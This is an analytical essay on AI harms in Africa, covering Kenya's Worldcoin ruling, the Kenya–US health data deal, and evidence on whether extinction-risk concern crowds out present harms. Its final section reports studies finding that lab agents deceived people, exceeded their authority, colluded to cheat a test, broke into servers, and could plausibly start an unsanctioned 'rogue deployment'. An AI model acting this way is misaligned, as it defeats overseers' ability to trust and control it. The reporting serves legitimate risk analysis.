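Worldcoin is the clearest case of data extraction in Africa so far. The project, co-founded by Sam Altman, offered people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes and faces, taken with a metal sphere called the Orb. *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) puts the number of Kenyans who took part at about 300,000, while *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts it at more than 350,000, a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide.

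In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled in May 2025 that people who received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for their data had not validly consented. Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed. She found that the companies had given vague or insufficient explanations, and that their local operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. She also found that the companies had sent the data abroad without showing that it would be protected there, had kept collecting it after Kenya's data regulator told them to stop, and had never properly assessed the risks. The companies replied that they had submitted an assessment and that the groups suing them had no right to bring the case.

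The judge especially criticized the payment, which she saw as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". This part of the ruling is more debatable than the rest. Fifty dollars is a lot of money to many Kenyans, and an offer that large can stop people from thinking about the risks. But critics of data extraction also complain that Africans get nothing for their data. If any payment large enough to tempt a poor person makes consent invalid, then poor people can never sell their data lawfully, and companies have a reason to offer them nothing. The stronger objection is that people did not know what they were selling.

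Justice Aburili gave the companies seven days to delete the scans. She did not ban the project permanently, but Worldcoin may not collect such data in Kenya without a proper risk assessment, or from people whose consent it has bought with cryptocurrency. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

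Nora Mbagathi directs the Katiba Institute, the Kenyan legal organisation that led the case. She said that people everywhere, but especially in Africa, "are considered an extractable data source" for commerce and for developing new and often discriminatory technologies. The ruling supports her complaint about data extraction, but its findings concern privacy and consent, and the judge did not find that anyone had used the scans to train an AI system.

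### The health agreement with the United States

On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a $2.45 billion health agreement covering HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases. The United States was to pay $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The accompanying data-sharing agreement would last seven years, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*, and required Kenya to provide login credentials "where appropriate".

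The public argument over Kenya's health data deal with the US began when a critic posted what appeared to be a model agreement on sharing biological specimens, which was probably not part of the deal. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) describes the post and the critic's claim that the agreement would give Washington complete access to Kenya's national health database under American law. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that the Kenyan government said it had signed no specimen agreement, but would share outbreak data on request if its regulators approved. The health minister, Aden Duale, promised that all shared data would be "de-identified and aggregated", in the words of allAfrica's *Govt Assures Public On Data Privacy* (2025).

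The text protected data better than early rumours had suggested, but less well than the minister had promised. The best short account is *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* by Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), two Nairobi lawyers and a professor at Warwick in England. It reports that Kenya kept sole ownership of the data and that Kenyan law would prevail in a dispute. Maleche and colleagues nevertheless call the arrangement ownership without control, because Kenya promised to withhold information about identifiable people only "to the maximum extent practical" and had no clear way to check what American officials did with the data or to make them delete it.

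Totals are much safer to share than individual records, but they can still reveal private information. If a clinic reports four girls under 18 with HIV in March and five in April, and only one girl registered there in between, anybody who knows her can work out her diagnosis. Munga and Mosero, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, note that researchers have repeatedly matched supposedly anonymous hospital records to named people. That evidence is about records rather than totals, so it applies to the agreement only if detailed data was shared under the "practical" exception, or if American officials could see it in the systems they logged into.

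Munga and Mosero also warn that companies could use Kenyan data to develop drugs or train AI models, with no guaranteed share in the products for Kenya. They say the data-sharing agreement set no binding limits on later uses. Maleche and colleagues say it expressly prohibited any use beyond the agreed purposes. They cite particular articles of the agreement, so their reading is probably the safer one. On that reading, training a commercial AI model would have broken the agreement, but Kenya might never have found out.

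Patients were not asked for their consent, and the government did not publish the terms until after it had signed. Kenya was not giving its data away for nothing, however. The return was money for treatment, and the courts had to weigh that against the risks:

- In December 2025, the High Court suspended the data sharing and then the whole agreement.
- On 12 May 2026, the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension. It gave its reasons in October, as allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026) reports. The government had said that the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans, and the judges feared that some patients would die without them.
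- On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both agreements void. She refused the government's request to delay the ruling for 30 days, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

According to KELIN (2026), the health rights organisation that Maleche runs, the December ruling was based on the government's failure to meet constitutional requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. It was not a finding that the United States was extracting Kenyan data, though critics may present it as one. A government that consulted the public properly might be able to sign much the same terms again.

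Both sides argued that the harm they feared could not be undone. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports that a petitioning consumer group said Kenyan courts and regulators would be unable to recall the data once it had gone abroad. The Citizen's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026) reports that petitioners also feared American pharmaceutical laboratories would use the data. The Court of Appeal called the death of a patient "an irreversible consequence". Death is plainly worse, but treating malaria does not require giving a foreign government loosely supervised access to a health database. Weak privacy can also harm health. Maleche and colleagues warn that people who fear exposure may avoid HIV or tuberculosis tests, though they do not measure how many would.

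### Testing the phrase "data colonialism"

Like Birhane in 2020, Segun and colleagues compare technology companies with colonial powers. They write of "data-colonial dependency" and a "digital land grab" by both American and Chinese companies, and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. The two Kenyan cases are a good test of how far the comparison holds.

| Feature of colonial extraction | Worldcoin | Health agreement |
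|---|---|---|
| Value accumulates abroad | The scans left Kenya, and people got about $50 each | Kenya had no guaranteed share in any products |
| People cannot freely refuse | No force, but poor people heard little about the risks | Patients had no say, and the government needed the money |
| The foreign party escapes control | The companies defied the regulator for a time | Kenya could not easily check how the data was used |
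| Local law is powerless | A Kenyan court ordered the data deleted | A Kenyan court voided the agreement |

The comparison explains the first three rows well. It shows why, when one side is much poorer and knows much less, a signature or a payment does not settle whether an exchange was fair. It also draws attention to local intermediaries, since colonial governments relied on them and Worldcoin had a Kenyan agent. It helps explain why Kenyans were so suspicious of an agreement that offered substantial benefits. Munga and Mosero note that the US government had itself rejected a World Health Organization arrangement for sharing pathogen data, saying it infringed American sovereignty.

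The comparison fails in the last row. Colonial subjects could not get a local judge to order the destruction of a London company's records. African governments have also bargained. Zimbabwe rejected its health agreement over data sharing, and Zambia questioned a request for up to 25 years of data in return for five years of aid. Senegal's agreement came with a statement that it gave the United States no access to private patient data. These countries have much less power than the United States, but they have some, and the word "colonialism" can obscure both that power and conflicts among Africans. Kenya's government signed the health agreement and defended it in court, and a Kenyan with HIV might reasonably have wanted it to survive.

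Data also differs from land and copper because copying it leaves the original in place. Kenya would still have had its health records after sharing them. But sharing data can still lead to serious losses of privacy, bargaining power and a share in what others make from it.

Another objection is that Africa's main data problem is a lack of data. The face datasets of 2017 contained few dark-skinned women, and speech and translation systems fail in languages with little training data. On this view, people who worry about foreigners taking African data have the problem backwards, because the patient whose translation says "insecticides" instead of "antibiotics" needs developers to have more data in her language.

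A country can lose control of a great deal of data and still be missing from the datasets that would make AI useful to its people, because the data involved and its uses are different. Scanning the eyes of 300,000 Kenyans did not help computers understand Kikuyu. Monthly totals of malaria cases may help American officials spot an outbreak, but they won't help a model translate a prescription. Absence from datasets can also lead to extraction if a company fills the gap by recording thousands of speakers for a small payment, then sells the finished product back to their government.

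Remedies for data extraction can conflict with remedies for bias. Kenya's Digital Health Act requires health data to stay on servers in the country, with a few exceptions. This makes extraction harder, but it also keeps the data from foreign developers who might have used it to build better tools for Kenyan patients. To build those tools themselves, Kenyans will need their own specialists and computing power, which the data requirement does not provide.

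## Evidence on whether extinction risk crowds out present harms

The distraction claim is that concern about extinction takes money and attention that would otherwise go to specialists, computing power, inspectors, lawyers and surveys of data workers. Researchers have looked for this effect in public opinion, news coverage, web searches, academic papers and grants, but hardly ever in African institutions.

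### The steps the claim needs

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction claim from newspapers, blogs and interviews and turned them into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
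3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

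They find little support for the causal steps. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush to build more powerful systems then made people worry. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but executives were prominent in policy debates in other industries too.

The second premise also assumes that attention and resources are zero-sum, so whatever one problem gains, another must lose. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule. They suggest that people who worry about extinction may start to notice other dangers of AI, and that rules for current systems may also reduce future risks. They concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, people worried about present harms may want developers to spend money on removing bias from training data, which might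 do nothing to prevent extinction.

One of their examples is now out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, which they took as a sign that politicians were still dealing with present harms. Newsom signed a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another that year. The fourth effect is therefore more real than it was when they wrote. But passing a law on catastrophic risk doesn't show that a law on bias failed because of it.

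Their analysis shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it does not show that the case is wrong. Showing that would require evidence of how hearing about extinction risk affects people's concern about present harms.

### Public opinion

The best evidence of this kind is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

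Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

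Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce a few apparent effects by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about extinction. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the adjustment.

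| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18* (1–5) | | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harms | | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

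Only the 0.42-point drop looks like distraction. It is about 5% of the scale's range, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third study, which was larger and meant to check such results, found no drop. But it included no Britons, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect confined to British readers, though there is no obvious reason to expect one.

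This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. It is much weaker evidence about governments and foundations. A respondent can give high scores to both extinction and bias, but an official with one vacancy to fill has to choose. Participants also saw only five headlines and answered soon afterwards, while ministers and funders have heard about extinction for years from colleagues, lobbyists and summit organisers. By 2024 the control group had probably heard a lot about extinction risk too, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure.

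Hoes and Gilardi recruited no participants in African countries. A Kenyan who knows a former content moderator might be harder or easier to distract from present harms than an American who has never met one. They also asked some participants to rank the risks and to say whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those questions address the dispute over priorities more directly, but the published analysis concentrates on the three ratings.

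### News coverage and web searches

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that extinction risk does not take up much of the news about AI, which is evidence against the claim that it crowds present harms out of public debate. The researchers collected English-language news about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. One article could appear in several categories.

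| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. African outlets gave existential risk the smallest share of coverage of any region, and societal risks the largest. Outlets in Europe and the Middle East gave existential risk the largest share, at 9%.

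The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. The study also left out everything published in French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili. But only very large errors would turn 7% into a dominant share.

Even a small share of coverage can displace other stories. These totals count a front-page story about extinction and a passing mention of bias as one article each. They also cover almost three years, so they don't show whether coverage of bias fell after the extinction statement of May 2023. None of the six categories isolates the treatment of data workers. Still, it is hard to see how the second- or third-rarest kind of AI story in African newspapers could be crowding out the most common.

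Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on attention from Grunewald (2023), who compared Google searches before, during and after the spring 2023 burst of publicity about extinction. Grunewald disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. His data are now more useful for understanding that period than for judging attention today.

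Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the publicity. That alone proves little, because interest in everything to do with AI was rising, and searches about bias might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald therefore built a simple causal model, assuming that general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and present harms, and that searches about extinction may also affect searches about present harms. He estimated this additional effect for 14 topics, people and organisations.

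For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Two of the other four rose with searches about extinction and two fell. When searches about extinction were one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher, searches for Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, were 0.4 standard deviations higher, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, were 0.3 higher. Searches for copyright were 0.3 lower and searches for AI ethics were 0.1 lower. The estimate for Timnit Gebru was 0.2 higher, but the true figure could have been zero.

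This pattern is less reassuring than Grunewald's overall conclusion that extinction risk had not reduced attention to present harms. The two clear gains were in searches for a critic and a campaign group, while the two clear losses were in searches for subjects. Perhaps journalists covering the extinction statement asked its best-known opponents to respond, which raised their profiles without making readers more curious about the harms they study. But the losses were small, "copyright" covers far more than AI, and the model is based on the assumption that no other event influenced both kinds of search, which a new chatbot with obvious faults could easily have done. Grunewald himself called the evidence weak.

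Orembo found the clearest sign of crowding out at the Bletchley summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth combined democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The British organisers explained that existing international processes and each country's own institutions were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible for a country with strong regulators but much less helpful to countries without them. Orembo makes the same complaint about the whole international safety agenda.

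### Academic research

Silva and Oduro, who work in Brazil and the United States respectively, argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and moved political attention away from harms that people already suffer. They counted conference papers and found that safety had overtaken ethics and that safety research almost never mentioned race. These findings are consistent with safety crowding out research on racial harm, but they don't show that there would have been more of that research if safety had not grown.

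Their own figures suggest that it was growing. The table compares the first and last years they studied. Percentages are of all papers the ten conferences accepted.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Ethics papers naming Black communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

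The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a new subject could grow without displacing an old one. Even in 2025, about seven in eight papers covered neither safety nor ethics. If safety papers did displace others, there were far more ordinary machine learning papers to displace than ethics papers.

There is one hint of displacement at the general machine learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, well below safety. Research on race also stayed concentrated in three small ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those focused on race. Silva and Oduro had said in advance that their expectation would be wrong if race research grew at the mainstream conferences alongside safety, and that did not happen. But race research could have stayed at the ethics conferences because safety crowded it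 out elsewhere, because mainstream reviewers had never welcomed it, or because researchers preferred an audience that would understand it.

The measure seems fairly reliable for this purpose. Silva and Oduro used one language model to classify the papers and another to check samples, including every paper focused on race. When the models disagreed about race, one of the authors read the abstract and agreed with the original label in 30 of 35 cases. The count misses papers that refer to Black people indirectly, such as "dark-skinned patients". More importantly for Africa, it could also miss a paper on speech recognition in Yoruba or the pay of labellers in Nairobi, which might never mention race.

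Their classification of ethics papers by main subject gives a better idea of how much attention African concerns receive. Of 4,226 ethics papers over six years, 58 were mainly about labour and data work and 42 were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, which together make up 2.4%. By comparison, 883 were about fairness in allocating things such as loans and jobs. Most ethics researchers, like most safety researchers, were studying other subjects, and concern about extinction is a poor explanation for what ethics researchers choose to study.

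Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction claim as one source of tension between the two fields, but they deliberately do not judge whether it is true. Their map of who writes with whom shows that the fields are separate, but separate fields could compete for the same grants or draw on different ones. Their data could support a better test because they record individual authors over several years. Researchers could count how many people who worked on fairness before 2023 had moved to safety by 2025. If many had, and nobody had replaced them, that would be evidence of displacement.

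### Money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is now much larger than the visible funding for AI's social effects. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grant-makers for people seeking grants, gives estimates that total about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder listed, with $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

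Humanity AI is the largest comparable commitment to present-day social concerns. Ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar, launched it on 14 October 2025, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's subjects as democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and includes automated lending decisions under security.

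Money for AI research in Africa comes mostly from other sources. The biggest public programme is AI for Development (AI4D), which Canada's International Development Research Centre runs with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025) puts the programme at £63.6 million over five years, for Africa and Asia together. Google announced $37 million in July 2025 (allAfrica, *Google Announces $37m Funding in Africa*). About two-thirds was for food security, and $3 million was for Masakhane, a group of researchers who build tools for African languages.

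| Funding | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, main philanthropic funders | About $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | About $1.8 billion |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| AI4D, Africa and Asia | £63.6 million over five years | About $17 million |
| Google, African AI | $37 million | No yearly figure |

On these figures, AI safety funders expect to give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. The true gap is probably smaller, because universities, governments and individual foundations also pay for research on bias and labour, though no one has totalled that funding. Some "safety" money also goes to present harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, includes AI's effects on young people among its priorities. But much of AI4D's and Google's money pays for building useful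 tools rather than studying harm.

To show displacement, critics need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work such as surveys of data workers in Nairobi, though a gap this large understandably looks unfair to people trying to fund that work. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, support about a dozen causes, and the organisation grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, the charity evaluator known for its malaria programmes. If their AI funding is taking money from anything, it is more likely to be global health than research on biased software. Coefficient reportedly gave around $1 billion in total in 2025 and is expected to give the same amount to AI safety alone in 2026. Unless its total giving grows, it will have to cut funding for other causes. Such cuts could be far more serious for Africans than the distraction critics usually describe, though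 the funding figures don't show that they have happened.

People who fund AI safety have a similar complaint about other causes. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. Few climate campaigners would agree that they took this money from AI safety, and a difference in funding cannot establish that one field has displaced another.

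Changes in funding over time are more informative. Grunewald looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms, including Gebru's institute, DAIR. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Ford's yearly support therefore rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, well over twice its previous grant.

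The evidence on DAIR is a little less favourable than it first appears, because the MacArthur Foundation also gave it $1 million for two years in 2021, and Grunewald's table shows no renewal. If there was none, DAIR's yearly income from the two foundations fell once the 2021 grants ran out, although new institutes often get unusually large first grants. By 2026 DAIR was receiving money from Humanity AI, and Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* lists it among nine organisations that got $500,000 each. These sums are tiny compared with Coefficient's budget, but they show that some critics of extinction talk could still raise money after that talk became prominent.

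### Money that reached Africa through the safety debate

Most of the roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit were about existential risk, but Britain and Canada also announced new money there for AI in developing countries. AI4D dates its £38 million partnership to the summit, and IDRC describes a C$130 million collaboration among a wider group of funders, including the Gates Foundation. The organisers may have used the summit to publicise plans they already had, so the announcements are weak evidence that concern about extinction brought Africa more money. They still count against the claim that a summit about frontier AI must have taken money away.

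The programme's work since then fits the critics' priorities fairly well. In 2025 IDRC invited African organisations to propose research on inequality and "AI Colonialism", with up to four grants of up to C$1 million each. That year it also announced an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, as IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* reports. The hub joined an existing network of laboratories at African universities without replacing any of them. Its stated aims are to get African priorities into global safety debates and to strengthen democracy and peace, so even IDRC's "safety" funding supports work on subjects that many critics care about. However, nobody outside the programme can see what else IDRC might have funded with that money.

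US politics has been a much more obvious threat to this funding. USAID, the American aid agency, belonged to the same group of funders and helped pay for a computing project before the US government restructured the agency. Critics asking why African AI researchers lack money should probably look at aid budgets before longtermism.

### How institutions set the agenda

Critics reasonably object that the survey experiments study the public, which does not decide what gets tested, funded or regulated. Silva and Oduro argue that developers, government safety institutes and research nonprofits choose which risks to measure. Those choices determine which tests people build, and the tests influence which research attracts grants and gets published. A bias researcher could be at a disadvantage at each stage even if all voters cared more about bias than extinction.

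Some influential people do rank extinction risk above present harms. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present dangers by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton has called machines that surpass humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If people with these views advise a government on what its safety institute should test, bias is likely to come second. But their statements are evidence of how they would use scarce resources, not of what institutions have done.

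Freire, Nahon and colleagues, most of whom work in Paris, draw the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They accept Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence about individuals, but regard the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of AI hype, thinks the evidence is against both versions. When Hoes and Gilardi published their paper, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's lobbying, even though they rarely wanted to work together. His main example is a good one, though American. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, privacy,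 fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities.

African policymaking may work differently because foreign funders have more influence over it. According to FCDO, researchers paid by AI4D helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's strategy. This is the kind of institutional influence that critics describe, and it could have brought concern about extinction into African policy, but these strategies hardly mention frontier risk. FCDO also judges the programme partly by how many countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers much more than preventing catastrophe. In this case, foreign influence seems to have favoured present harms.

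Existential risk takes up so little space in African strategies that it cannot be directly displacing much there, so any serious effect would have to be indirect. International safety institutes might ignore failures that matter in Africa, as Orembo argues, or well-paid safety fellowships might attract the few specialists African regulators need. Both effects are plausible, but a survey of American readers or a count of conference papers would not detect either.

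### The test nobody has done

The missing evidence would come from African ministries, funders and regulators. Researchers could record a data protection authority's staff numbers each year from 2021, the number of complaints about automated decisions it investigated, and the days its officials spent on frontier AI. They could also examine a funder's rejected and successful applications. The distraction claim would have strong support if good proposals on data work started to fail when calls for safety research opened, and the total budget had not changed.

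Kenya would be a useful place to start, because its government has been more involved in international safety work than most African governments. Researchers could compare its enforcement record before and after the Bletchley summit with the records of countries that did not attend, such as Senegal or Zambia. The comparison would be rough, because the countries differ in many other ways and a single large case can occupy a small regulator for a year.

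The available evidence from Kenya does not suggest that its institutions lost interest in present harms. After Bletchley, its courts ruled against Meta on jurisdiction and against Worldcoin on consent. But campaigners and workers brought those cases, and judges have to hear the cases brought to them. A regulator has more freedom to choose what to investigate, so the investigations it did not open would be better evidence than the courts' judgments. Such omissions would be harder to trace, because an official who was too busy preparing for a safety summit to inspect a lending app would leave no judgment.

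## How credible the extinction risk is and whether it would reach Africa

Even complete records from ministries and funders would not fully settle the dispute, because whether attention to extinction is wasted also depends on how likely extinction is. If the risk is negligible, an official in Nairobi who spends a week on it has wasted that time, even if no other work suffers. If the risk is substantial, ignoring it harms Africans too, since extinction would kill them along with everyone else.

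### The case that the risk is speculative

Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from how often similar drivers have crashed before. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because it has never happened. The absence of past extinctions offers only limited reassurance, since nobody would be alive to count one. Every estimate therefore relies on argument and judgement, and sceptics are right to ask for something firmer.

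The most direct attempt to test the argument against evidence is *Humanity in the Age of AI*, by El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis. He examines three steps that he thinks any AI catastrophe would need: AI would have to improve itself repeatedly, become far more intelligent than people, and have goals that conflict lethally with theirs. He finds that none of these had happened by November 2025. Experiments in self-improvement made modest gains over a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had conceived every major design advance since 2023.

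His two main charts are weaker than this summary suggests. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of a take-off. But he calculated the line from growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth returns, so it could not have shown a take-off even if one had occurred. The other shows yearly spending on AI research rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top. He also writes that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but cites no measurements.

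El Louadi wants governments to put "observable" risks ahead of "speculative" ones. But one of his observable risks, that AI threatens more than 300 million jobs, is also a forecast.

He argues that people should be more sceptical because sixty years have passed without an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. But missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory predicts that it should have appeared by now. No computer in 1985 could do AI research, so the lack of an explosion then is very weak evidence against a later one. Only the few years since AI became good at writing software are informative.

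### What changed in 2026

El Louadi's claim that people control every stage of AI's improvement has held up worse than the rest of his case. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a study of Anthropic based on about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI's own help. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's wide uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

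Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Public models have also improved quickly. METR measures them by how long people need to do the tasks that the models can complete, and in its original results that time doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results with tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

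There is also evidence about how AI behaves. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. According to the investigation summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July had also worked together to cheat on their test.

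This behaviour matches part of the theory. Swoboda and colleagues explain that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The agents of 2026 did forbidden things to succeed at a task. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, the behaviour that would matter most for extinction.

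### Why this does not make extinction likely

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, because an explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Suppose AI's capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on). Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Physical limits would eventually end the pattern, but AI might be vastly more capable by then. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, progress would slow down, even with AI doing most of the research.

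In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that METR's findings made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. Extra AI labour seems to have doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. Such a shortage could still appear later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

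AI is also much weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with companies' data on their own research. At 80% reliability, benchmarks suggest that agents can handle tasks 33 times as long as those they handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they handle inside Google. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle grew between June and October, but much more slowly than forecast, which is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation.

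An argument with several uncertain steps is hard to confirm with evidence about one of them. Suppose extinction requires that AI comes to do all AI research, that this produces a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with human survival, and that people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk of extinction at about 6%. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance puts it at 0.01%. If the record of 2026 persuades the second person that the first step is 90% likely, their estimate rises only to 0.09%. That record is mostly evidence about the first step. It also suggests that AI will sometimes disobey people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would have lethal goals and achieve them.

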